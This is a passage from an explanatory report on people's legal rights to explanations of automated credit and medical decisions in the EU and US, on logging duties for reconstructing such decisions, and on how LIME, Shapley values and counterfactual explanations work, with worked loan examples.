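The phone company, not Dun & Bradstreet, refused CK. However, the Court of Justice held in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, that a credit bureau's calculation of a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to make a contract. The court thereby rejected the argument that the bureau merely supplies a number. According to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), the ruling brings some partly automated decisions under the article, where the automated part plays a determining role.

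This ruling lets a loan applicant ask the bureau directly to explain its model, which the bureau could otherwise have refused to do. But if the loan officer treats the score as one consideration among several and often lends to people below the cut-off, Article 22 and the right to an explanation that depends on it may not apply.

A newer EU law on consumer credit, Directive 2023/2225, narrows this gap for loans. EU countries must apply it from 20 November 2026. It covers any creditworthiness assessment that *involves* automated processing of personal data. Borrowers can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view and request a review.

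In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of cases in which companies may automate decisions. A company could then rely on a contract even if a person could have made the decision. That change would mainly make automation easier to justify, while the duty the judges enforced for CK is in Article 15.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 13 of the AI Act has a different purpose from Article 13 of the GDPR. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it properly. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, the features that help to explain its output. The bank receives this information as the deployer, but the article gives the applicant no right to it.

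Article 86 gives her a right of her own to an explanation from the bank. Under the European Commission's text, it covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" an AI system's output, so it can apply even when a person makes the final choice, which is its main advantage over the GDPR. AlgoSoc gives the example of public bodies that use software to select people for human officials to investigate for fraud, as Rotterdam did with its welfare recipients.

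The Article 86 right is limited to uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, employment, education and public benefits. It also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so a loan applicant refused by a fully automated system would normally use the GDPR. AlgoSoc worries that companies will exempt themselves by claiming their software performs only a narrow or preparatory task. A credit bureau could not do this, because credit scoring profiles people, and the Act always treats Annex III systems that do so as high-risk.

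It is unclear when the right starts. In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the Act. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), notes that technical standards and national authorities were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Under the new timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act applies generally from 2 August 2026, but the first three sections of Chapter III apply only from December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for those covered by Annex I. These sections contain the classification of systems as high-risk, the logging duty, and the main duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which is not on the list of postponed parts.

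On one reading, people have therefore had the right since August 2026. Lawmakers were precise about what they postponed, exempting a single paragraph of Article 6 from the delay, and they could have postponed Article 86 too. A bank also doesn't need a technical standard to tell an applicant why it refused her.

On the other reading, the right does not yet cover any system. Article 86 covers "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6 makes the listed systems high-risk, subject to exceptions. The relevant parts of Article 6 do not apply until December 2027. The bank may also need information from the bureau, which Article 13 does not require the bureau to supply until then.

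The second reading fits the words of Article 86 somewhat better, since the article does not simply refer to everything on the Annex III list. But Article 6 has been part of the law since 2024, and a court could use it as a definition before anyone has duties under it, so a cautious bank would answer requests for explanations now. The uncertainty matters most to people whose cases were decided by an official with advice from software, because they are least likely to have a right under the GDPR.

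### Credit refusals in the United States

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending. It requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. If the lender refuses her, it must either give the reasons in the notice or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days. If she asks, it has 30 days to reply.

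The lender's reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender cannot just cite its internal standards or tell an applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score. The official commentary on the rule requires the actual reasons, even if the applicant cannot see what they have to do with repaying a loan, and gives the age of a car as an example. But the reasons can be very brief. According to the commentary, a lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived there for too short a time. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

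If the lender used a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the bureau and disclose the score it used, the range of possible scores and the key factors that lowered the applicant's score. The applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it.

In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued circulars warning lenders that using a complicated algorithm does not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The circulars were guidance, and the duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so lenders would still have to give these reasons if the circulars were withdrawn.

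American applicants have had this right for decades, and they receive the notice even if they don't know a model was involved. But the notice gives them less detail than CK won. An applicant might learn that the length of her credit history counted against her without learning that the bureau looks for an account at least five years old.

### Colorado's 30-day notice

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The earlier law would have required companies to guard against discrimination by their AI systems and to assess the systems' impact every year (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*). The new law drops both duties and mainly requires companies to tell people about decisions. Companies will therefore have less obligation to look for bias across thousands of cases, although Coloradans will know more about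 their own.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers lending, housing, jobs, education, insurance, health care and public benefits. It applies when a system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the result. If the decision goes against a person, the deployer must give her a plain description of the decision and the system's role in it within 30 days. The deployer must also tell her how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. She can request the correction of factual errors, but not of scores or opinions. She can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable".

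The statute does not mention reasons. A company could describe the decision and the system's role by writing that it refused the application because of a low automated score. The duty to give reasons comes from the attorney general's rules, which must be in place by 1 January 2027. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), requires a company to give the principal reasons "with specificity". "Credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough, but a reference to internal policies would not. The company would also have to disclose any score that was among the principal reasons and identify the data behind it.

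The draft goes further than Regulation B on inferences. An employer that rejected an applicant because software inferred her social class from her job history and neighbourhood would have to tell her about the inference and the data behind it. A company would also break the draft rules if it could not accurately explain the principal reasons why the system influenced the decision. This requirement does not settle whether some black-box models would be ruled out.

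Businesses objected to parts of a revised draft of 6 October, including a rule that would presume a system influenced a decision if a reviewer saw the output and the decision matched it, unless the company showed otherwise. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer reached the same conclusion independently. That is true, but the company can rebut it with records of the independent review, while the person who lost out has no way of knowing what the reviewer was thinking.

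Crenshaw also opposes requiring deciders to reveal final scores, because people could use them to reverse-engineer the model. This objection is weak for lenders, since federal law already requires them to disclose the credit bureau scores they rely on. The objection to naming every source of data, including those further up the chain, is stronger, because a bank may not know where a data broker got its information. But an applicant who has to correct an error at its source needs someone to identify that source.

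Colorado's statute is weaker than the GDPR on trade secrets. A company can withhold a trade secret if it notifies the person that it has withheld something, and it does not first have to show the material to a court or regulator. Developers may also withhold information from the companies that use their systems. The August draft would require developers to supply a substitute that meets the statute without revealing the secret.

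The law may also go unenforced for a while. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the original act. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) reports that a federal court, at both sides' request, barred the attorney general from acting on violations of that act or its replacement. The bar covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was still suspended. Only the attorney general can enforce the statute, so a person who receives no notice during that period may have no remedy under it.

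### California's narrower rules

California's rules require more detail but cover fewer decisions. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue, and only to systems that decide without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The rules don't apply to a company that employs such a reviewer, but Colorado may still require it to notify the person.

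Before using a covered system, a business must tell people what kinds of personal information affect the output, how it will use the output and what happens if they opt out. Afterwards, people can ask how the system processed their information, what it produced and what part the output played in the decision. With some exceptions, the business must also let them opt out beforehand or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

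California's rules would rarely help an applicant for a bank loan. They depend on the state's privacy law, which exempts personal information covered by the main federal law on financial privacy, and that federal law generally covers a bank's loan files. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado publishes draft ADMT regulations* (2026) notes that Colorado's act covers data sets that California exempts. California's rules matter more to a job applicant whom an employer's software rejected before anyone read her application.

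### The missed alert

None of these laws gives the dead man's family a dependable right to know why the sepsis software failed to raise an alert. The GDPR does not protect the data of people who have died, although individual countries may. Emergency triage software is on the AI Act's Annex III list, but a ward monitor is more likely to count as high-risk because it is a medical device. That would put it under Annex I and outside Article 86.

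The family would do no better in the United States. Regulation B concerns credit. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Colorado largely exempts health organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, apart from a general notice about the technology they use and some disclosures about financial assistance. California's rules apply to the "provision or denial" of health care by a system acting alone, but nurses and doctors decided on treatment at the hospital.

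These gaps exist because lawmakers wrote the duties for decisions that someone announces, such as a refusal or a dismissal. Nobody announces a score that stays below the alert level, and the staff may not think of it as a decision. The family would have to rely on medical records, whatever the hospital logged and, if they sue, the court's power to order disclosure.

### Three notices for one refusal

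Suppose the bureau scored the loan applicant with the original five-line points card and the bank refused her automatically. In Europe she asks the bureau for an explanation under the GDPR and receives this letter within a month:

> We calculated your score from five facts about you. You received 30 points for having no missed payments in two years and 15 for living at the same address for three years. You received no points for the other three. Your oldest account is three years old, and we award points for five years or more. We recorded four credit applications in the past year, and we award points for two or fewer. Your debts are more than a third of your yearly income. Your total was 45, and your bank required 65. You would have reached 65 if your oldest account had been open for five years, or if you had made no more than two applications. We enclose a copy of your data. You may ask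 for a person to review the decision, give your view and contest the result.

If the bureau claimed that the points were a trade secret, it would have to show the card to the authority or a court, and the applicant might receive only the facts used and the changes that would have reversed the result.

In most of the United States, the bank would write to her without waiting for a request:

> We cannot approve your loan. The principal reasons are the length of your credit history, the number of your recent credit applications, and your debts relative to your income. We used a credit score of 45, on a scale from 0 to 100, supplied by the bureau named below. The reasons above are also the key factors that lowered your score. The bureau did not make this decision and cannot tell you why we made it. You can get a free copy of your report from the bureau within 60 days and dispute any inaccurate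 information.

The full notice would also give the date of the score, contact details for the bureau, and a statement that federal law forbids discrimination in lending. It would not have to include the five-year line or the number of points she needed.

In Colorado, a lender can use the federal notice if it adds what the state requires. The August draft asks for instructions on getting more information and an explanation of her rights. The statute appears to require slightly more, because it accepts the federal notice only if that notice also meets Colorado's own requirements, which include describing the system's role. A careful bank would therefore add:

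> An automated scoring system made this decision, and no employee reviewed it. You can use this link to see the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. You can also request your data, correct factual errors and ask for a person to reconsider your application there.

The applicant can sue the bank under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act if it leaves out the reasons federal law requires. If it leaves out the paragraph Colorado requires, she can only complain to the attorney general, who must usually give the bank 60 days to correct the violation before taking action.

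## Logging duties, and what a record can reconstruct

The family of the man who died of sepsis has no dependable right to an explanation, so what they learn will depend on what the hospital and its software supplier recorded. The loan applicant can ask for an explanation, but it will also depend on whether somebody kept the details of her score. Several laws now require records, but an organisation could comply with some of them and still be unable to reconstruct a particular decision.

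### What traceability means

Engineers use the word traceability for links between the parts of a project. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) follows the software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 in defining it as the degree to which someone can establish relationships between items such as a requirement, a component and a test. In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll goes further and requires an organisation to establish how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. Records of what the machine did must therefore connect to the human decisions behind it.

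The hospital's log entry for 02:15, with a score of 27 and an alert level of 29, meets only part of this definition. To find out why the hospital set the level at 29, an investigator would need the test results it had at the time and a note of who accepted that the software would miss some cases. In *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues distinguish between records from a system, such as the 02:15 entry, and records about it, such as that note. Automatic logging produces only records from the system.

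Even together, these records would not explain the score of 27. They might show that the developers trained the model on much younger patients, which would be a good reason to distrust it, but they would not show how the model weighed the man's test results.

A complete trace doesn't show that anyone acted sensibly. *From Traceability to Justifiability*, which concerns AI agents that write code, treats whether the evidence available at the time supported each step as a separate property. For example, a hospital might have complete records showing that it set the alert level at 29 because that was the default, but those records wouldn't show that 29 was a sensible choice.

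### What the AI Act and Colorado require

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the AI Act as amended in July 2026. Article 12, which takes effect in December 2027 at the earliest, requires logs of events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use.

The article sets minimum log contents for only one type of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a police database. These systems must be able to log when each use started and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The article has no such list for credit scores or sepsis alerts. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* advises deciding what to record based on the system's purpose and a risk assessment.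 In practice, the company that built the sepsis software therefore largely decides what evidence will exist when it fails.

| Rule | Who keeps the records | What they keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 18 | Provider | Technical documentation, quality-management documents, certificates and declarations | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Provider | Automatic logs under its control | Six months |
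| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployer | Automatic logs under its control | Six months |
| Colorado | Developer | Records that show it complied with the statute | Three years after creating the record |
| Colorado | Deployer | Records that show it complied with the statute | Three years after the decision |

The logs must be kept for at least six months, and for a period that suits the system's purpose. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change this period. Article 26, as published by the European Commission, requires banks to keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires. Authorities can obtain a provider's logs by making a reasoned request under Article 21, but none of these articles gives the loan applicant a right to see them.

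The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) confirms the three-year minimum for both developers and deployers. Two law firms' summaries give the starting points for that period: Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* for deployers and Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* for developers. Three years is much longer than six months, but the records serve a narrower purpose. The Senate's version of 6 May 2026, published by the Colorado General Assembly, suggests that a deployer keep version identifiers and changelogs where applicable, and its list does not mention inputs or scores. A bank might therefore have the records to prove that it sent a proper notice but not those it needs to recalculate the score.

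Technical standards may eventually fill some of the gaps. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, had reached its final draft by 5 June 2026. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also lists it as a final draft. A related European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May. Neither was final when Smith wrote. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gave June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970.

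The European draft is meant to become a harmonised standard, so a company that follows it could presume that it meets the corresponding part of the Act. According to the German engineering association VDE, the draft sets requirements for using risk management to identify which events to log. The provider would therefore still decide much of what is logged.

### Recorders in cars and robots

The rule for automated driving is much more specific. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), in its original version, covers systems that steer a car and control its speed at up to 60 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The car must record when the system switches on or off, whether the driver took over by steering, braking or accelerating, and when and why the system asked the driver to take control. The system may run only while the recorder is working, and if the recorder fails, the car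 must ask the driver to take over.

These events show whether the system or a person was driving, but not why a car failed to brake. This reflects the recorder's main objectives, which a UNECE working party agreed were to monitor safety and identify when the system was in control, although people could also use the data to settle liability. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes work on a new generation of recorders that would also support incident investigation.

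In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems continuously record sensor data and relevant internal data, as an aircraft's flight recorder does, to help explain accidents. (Investigators can open and read this kind of black box, so it is almost the opposite of a black-box model.) The proposal makes most sense where there may be no human witness. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) notes that a car without a human driver could hold the only record of its own collision.

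Webb, Jirotka and colleagues, who are developing the idea for social robots, intend the data to be one part of a wider investigation. In the sepsis case, for example, a log might show that a blood result reached the software four hours after a nurse took the sample, but someone would still have to ask the laboratory what happened in between.

The driving rule, which forbids a system to run without a working recorder, would suit only some high-stakes systems. The bank could follow it, because it can delay a loan decision for an hour while someone repairs the log. Under the same rule, the hospital's patients would lose their sepsis alerts whenever the logging failed, so the hospital should keep the alerts running and have the software warn a technician.

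### Replaying the loan refusal

Suppose the credit bureau's 500-tree model scored the loan applicant on 3 March and the bank refused her. In November, an investigator wants to repeat the calculation and check the decision. She needs the following:

1. **Raw inputs.** The bureau's file on the applicant as it stood on 3 March, with four credit applications and their dates.
2. **Preprocessing.** The code that turned the file into numbers for the model. It counted the applications made in the previous 12 months, and would have filled in an average income if hers had been missing.
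3. **Model version.** The trained model that was running on 3 March, with an identifier that connects it to her score.
4. **Output.** The score of 0.38.
5. **Threshold.** The bank's cut-off that day, which was 0.45.
6. **Human action.** Whether an employee saw the score, what else he looked at, and whether he could have approved the loan anyway.
7. **Timestamps.** The time of each step.
8. **Protection against alteration.** Some way to tell whether anyone has changed the record since.

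Timestamps show the order of events and can also be needed to reproduce a score. If the investigator reruns the preprocessing code with November's date, three of the four credit applications may be more than a year old, and the code will count only one. The score would then differ from the original, even though every stored fact was correct.

The bureau holds the first four items, and the bank holds the cut-off and the record of what its employee did. Under the AI Act, each must keep only the logs under its own control, and the articles on logs do not mention a shared reference number. Without such a number, the investigator may struggle to prove that a score in the bureau's log is the one the bank used, particularly if the applicant applied to several banks that week.

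A common way to protect logs from alteration is to give every entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. Changing an old entry would change its fingerprint and every later one. The bank could still rewrite the whole chain, so it should regularly deposit the latest fingerprint with someone outside the bank. Article 12 does not mention protecting logs from later changes, though one respondent told Chappidi and colleagues about employees who altered records in bulk to meet performance targets and changed them back after the audit.

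Fingerprints cannot show whether an entry was true when it was made. They would have preserved the wrong answer to question 19 on Glenn Rodríguez's COMPAS form without revealing the error.

If all eight items are in order, the investigator gets 0.38 again and knows that the recorded inputs and model produced the score. She also has a working copy of the model, so she can reduce the number of credit applications from four to two and see how the score changes, much as the reporters did with Rotterdam's welfare model.

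### A replay that fails

Suppose the bureau retrained its model on 17 March, two weeks after the refusal, and saved the new model over the old one. Its log recorded the model's name but no version. The applicant complains in June, and the bureau reruns her stored inputs with the date set to 3 March.

| | Log of 3 March | Replay in June |
|---|---|---|
| Credit applications in the past year | 4 | 4 |
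| Model | Consumer credit model | Consumer credit model |
| Score | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Bank's cut-off | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Result | Refuse | Approve |

The replay cannot show why the two scores differ. The model has changed, but the old software might also have had a fault on 3 March, or someone might have altered the stored score or inputs. Each of these would produce the same table. The applicant could therefore reasonably think the replay proves she should have had the loan, and the bureau could not show that the model change accounts for the whole difference.

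A version number would have shown that the June replay used a different model. The bureau would also have needed the old model to confirm the score of 0.38. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, but its list does not include the trained model. The appliedAI Institute recommends unique identifiers for datasets and training runs, so that developers can reconstruct how they made a model. This could let the bureau rebuild a lost version if it also kept the data and any random settings used in training.

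The faulty log is still useful. If the applicant made only two credit applications that year, she can point to the four it recorded and ask the bureau to correct its file, without needing a replay of the decision.

### Language models and agents

Replaying a decision is harder if the bank uses a language model, which produces text one small piece at a time. At each step the model calculates a probability for each possible next piece, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. The same application can therefore lead to different recommendations. Operators can set the software to always pick the likeliest piece, but small differences in how the computers carry out the arithmetic can still change the text.

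Suppose the bank reruns the applicant's prompt 20 times with the original model and settings, and gets 14 recommendations to refuse and six to approve. The bank cannot tell from these reruns what the model wrote on 3 March, so it needs to have stored that text. The reruns do show that her refusal was partly a matter of chance, which the log alone could not show. That seems to give her a better ground for complaint than most explanations would.

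Many companies also use a model that runs on its developer's computers. The developer may update the model under the same name or withdraw it, and the bank usually cannot keep a copy. The bank can ask for a dated version and a promise to keep it available, but a small lender has little bargaining power. The bank should store the full prompt, settings and output when it makes each decision, because it may never be able to rerun the model.

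AI agents create more to record because they use software tools and act on the results. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) examines OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, send messages and keep a memory between tasks. The paper defines traceability for agents as the ability to reconstruct the inputs, intermediate decisions, memory use and tool calls behind an action. If a lending agent looked up an applicant's employer on a website, the log must contain the page as the agent received it, because a link may later lead to different content.

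Long chains of steps make an exact replay unlikely. If an agent takes 40 steps and each has an independent 98 percent chance of producing the same result in a replay, the chance that all of them do is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 percent. One different search early on can lead the agent to different documents for the rest of the task.

An investigator can often trace an AI decision without being able to replay it. *From Observability to Significance in Distributed Information Systems* (2019) says that people in computing confuse the two, and that someone can trace a river to its source without making it flow backwards. Tracing requires keeping all information about origins. For agents, a complete record of each step is therefore more valuable than an attempt to run everything again. The record should include any reasoning the model wrote, although that text is another output and may not describe what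 the model computed.

Even a complete technical log can miss what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough to satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight. If an AI agent recommends refusing a loan and a loan officer clicks "confirm", the log may not show whether he thought he was making the decision or just forwarding it. He may also have used a system that the bank doesn't log. A practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described colleagues copying AI-generated content into their work with no record of where it came from.

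### Cost, privacy and the surveillance of staff

Storage is a poor reason to refuse to keep detailed logs for ordinary scoring models, though companies sometimes object to the cost. A bank that makes a million decisions a year and stores 20 kilobytes for each needs 20 gigabytes a year, and three years of records would fit on a cheap memory stick. A hospital that scores 500 monitored patients every 15 minutes produces about 17.5 million scores a year, which would take up 350 gigabytes at the same size per record. Logs for agents need more space. At two megabytes per decision, the bank's million decisions would take up two terabytes a year.

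Keeping old models is also cheap if they are small. A model of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine levels of questions, has at most about 510,000 branching points and end points, which take up roughly 10 megabytes at 20 bytes each. A bureau that retrained every two weeks would add about 260 megabytes a year. Paying people to keep old software working, secure the records and answer requests for them costs more. Adding logs to an existing system also takes work, and at least 19 percent of the organisations in Chappidi and colleagues' survey had added them this way. The cost objection is therefore more persuasive for a small clinic than for a credit bureau, and it supports requiring the provider to build in the logging.

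Privacy is a more serious concern. A log that can replay a loan decision contains the applicant's income, debts and payment history, and an agent's log may contain entire emails. The GDPR forbids organisations from keeping personal data for longer than they need it. They can reduce the risk with little loss to the record, for example by storing names separately, restricting access and deleting entries on a fixed date. Removing the applicant's income from the log would protect her more, but would make the replay impossible. A fingerprint of the deleted data could confirm that a file is the original, but could not recreate it.

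The applicant has an interest in the bank keeping her record, at least while she can still challenge the refusal. The case for keeping equally detailed records of people whose loans were approved is less obvious, but one reason is that a regulator cannot tell from refusals alone whether the bank treats women worse than men. Records without names would usually be enough for this comparison.

Logs also expose employees to scrutiny. The hospital's log may show which nurse dismissed an alert and that she took two seconds to do it. An investigator would want this information after a death, but a manager could use the same entries to rank nurses every month. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who worked with algorithmic systems, and 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them thought the changes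 were positive. The researchers recruited them online, and most had five years' experience or less, so the figures are only a rough guide to how common resistance is.

Staff resistance can make the log less accurate. A nurse who expects a reprimand for every dismissed alert may learn to just click "reviewed", and the log will then show careful reviews that never happened. The hospital can reduce this risk by letting only investigators see staff names, and only after a serious incident or complaint. Managers could still see how often each ward dismisses alerts, which is usually what they need to decide whether the alert level is wrong.

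## How black boxes are explained after the fact, and how reliable the explanations are

With a complete log, an investigator can rerun the credit bureau's 500 trees and get the loan applicant's score of 0.38 again. The rerun confirms the score but does not show which facts about her produced it. To find out, the investigator has to change the inputs and see how the score changes. LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations are three ways of doing this, and they can give different answers for the same applicant.

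The differences are easiest to see in a model small enough to work through by hand. Suppose another lender has a black box that uses only income and debts to give each applicant an approval probability. The lender approves anyone with 0.35 or more, and explains a refusal by comparing the applicant with a reference applicant who has typical income and debts.

| Income | Debts | Approval probability |
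|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant's | Reference applicant's | 0.60 |
| Hers | Reference applicant's | 0.50 |
| Reference applicant's | Hers | 0.40 |
| Hers | Hers | 0.20 |

The lender refuses her because the model gives her a probability of 0.20. Her income alone would lower the reference applicant's probability by 0.10 and her debts alone by 0.20, but together they lower it by 0.40. The extra 0.10 comes from the combination, perhaps because the model counts debts more heavily when the borrower earns little. An explanation that gives each fact a separate share of the reduction has to assign that 0.10 to income, debts or both.

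### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, builds a simple model that imitates the black box for people much like the applicant. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method, which works as follows:

1. Make many altered versions of her application, each with some of her facts replaced.
2. Run every version through the black box and record the output.
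3. Give each version a weight, which is larger the more closely it resembles her real application.
4. Fit a simple model to these outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few facts, so that errors on the closest versions count most.
5. Report the facts that matter most in the simple model as the reasons.

LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L measures how badly g matches the black box f on the altered applications, π weights those applications by closeness, and Ω penalises complexity so that g does not become as unreadable as f.

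An application with two facts has only four possible versions, one for each row of the table. Suppose that replacing one fact halves a version's weight and replacing both quarters it. The best-fitting sum then subtracts about 0.17 for her income and 0.27 for her debts, and gives her 0.21 where the black box gave 0.20. If each replacement instead cuts the weight to a tenth, the sum subtracts 0.19 and 0.29. Debts come first both times, but a model with 305 facts may have many with nearly equal shares, and their order could easily change with the weighting. With that many facts, LIME can test only a random sample of the possible versions, so a second run may also give different shares. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking the sources of uncertainty in training a LIME explanation.

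LIME takes little computing time and can be very useful to developers. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction from a model with 1,000 trees. They also applied LIME to a program that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones with 94 percent accuracy. The explanation showed, as the accuracy figure had not, that the program relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were atheist posts.

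### Shapley values

SHAP divides the full difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and the reference among the applicant's facts. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) takes the rule for this from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. The calculation starts with the reference, swaps in the applicant's facts one at a time, records how much each swap changes the output, and averages each fact's effect over every possible order.

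| Order | Change from income | Change from debts |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.60 to 0.50, or −0.10 | 0.50 to 0.20, or −0.30 |
| Debts first | 0.40 to 0.20, or −0.20 | 0.60 to 0.40, or −0.20 |
| **Average** | **−0.15** | **−0.25** |

The two averages add up to −0.40, which is the whole gap between 0.60 and 0.20. SHAP has split the extra 0.10 equally between income and debts. For any number of facts n, the attribution of fact i is

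φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other facts. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i, which is always one half when there are two facts. v(S) is the model's output when the facts in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values, so the second bracket is the change in output from adding fact i to S. With 305 facts there are more than 10⁹¹ sets, so programs estimate the sum from a sample or use shortcuts that work for a particular kind of model.

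Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that give each fact one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values meet three conditions:

- The attributions add up to the model's actual output.
- A missing fact gets zero.
- If the model changes so that a fact contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other facts are, its attribution does not fall.

LIME breaks the first condition in the example, because its sum comes to 0.21.

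This is a good reason to prefer Shapley values to other attributions, but the result still depends on the reference, so there is no single right answer. Suppose the lender chose a reference applicant with a typical income and debts as high as hers. The model gives that applicant 0.40, so the gap is only 0.20, and the Shapley values now attribute all of it to her income and none to her debts. Both attributions are correct, but they would lead to opposite letters. SHAP programs usually average over many reference people instead of using one, but someone still has to choose those people.

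The reference matters even more for the missed sepsis alert. The man's score at 02:15 was 27. If the average patient on the ward scores 12, attributions relative to that average must add up to +15, and the family would receive mostly reasons why the software rated his risk *higher* than others'. Attributions relative to a patient who scored 40 and triggered an alert must add up to −13, and they would answer the family's question by showing what kept his score down.

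### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling people how the facts would have had to differ for them to get the result they wanted. In their example, someone with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and would have received it with £45,000. A computer can find such a statement by solving

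min over x′, max over λ:  λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x stands for the applicant's real facts, x′ for an altered version of them, y′ for the output she needs, and d for the distance between x and x′. The first term penalises outputs far from y′, and the second penalises changes to her real facts. The computer finds the best x′, raises λ to increase the first penalty, and repeats both steps until the output is close enough to y′.

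In the two-fact model, the cut-off is 0.35. With the reference applicant's income and her own debts, she would score 0.40 and get the loan. With her own income and the reference applicant's debts, she would score 0.50 and also get it. The lender can therefore truthfully tell her that a higher income would have reversed the refusal, even though SHAP ranks her debts first. SHAP divides up the whole shortfall, while a counterfactual describes one way of making up enough of it. If the cut-off were 0.45, only the change in debts would be enough, but the Shapley values would stay the same because they don't depend on the cut-off.

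The distance measure determines which change the computer picks. Suppose an applicant earns $6,000 less than the reference applicant and owes $5,000 more, and the search can only replace a fact with the reference value. In dollars, the change in debt is smaller, so the computer picks debt. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the median absolute deviation, which is how far people typically are from the median for that fact. If that is $8,000 for income and $4,000 for debt, the distances are 0.75 and 1.25, so the explanation given is her income.

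They tested several distance measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With plain squared distance, the search barely changed the exam scores and produced impossible grade averages, such as −1.6 and 8.4. Their preferred measure produced usable explanations, such as that one student would have had an average prediction with an exam score of 34.0. Under the same measure, the explanations for two Black students were that they would have needed both a higher exam score and to be white, which exposed the model's use of race. None of the white students' explanations mentioned race, so anyone who saw only those would have had no reason to suspect that the model used it.

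Wachter and colleagues often prefer to give a person several counterfactuals, because she may be unable to make the smallest change. Counterfactuals also leave out how facts affect each other. A loan applicant may be told, correctly, that a higher income would have changed the model's decision, but if she takes a better-paid job to raise her income, she may lose points for having started it recently.

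### Whether a partial explanation can be good enough

Rudin points out that an explanation that matched a black box on every input would be equivalent to it, so any other explanation must be wrong for some inputs. She concludes that people who cannot tell which explanations are wrong can trust neither the explanations nor the black box.

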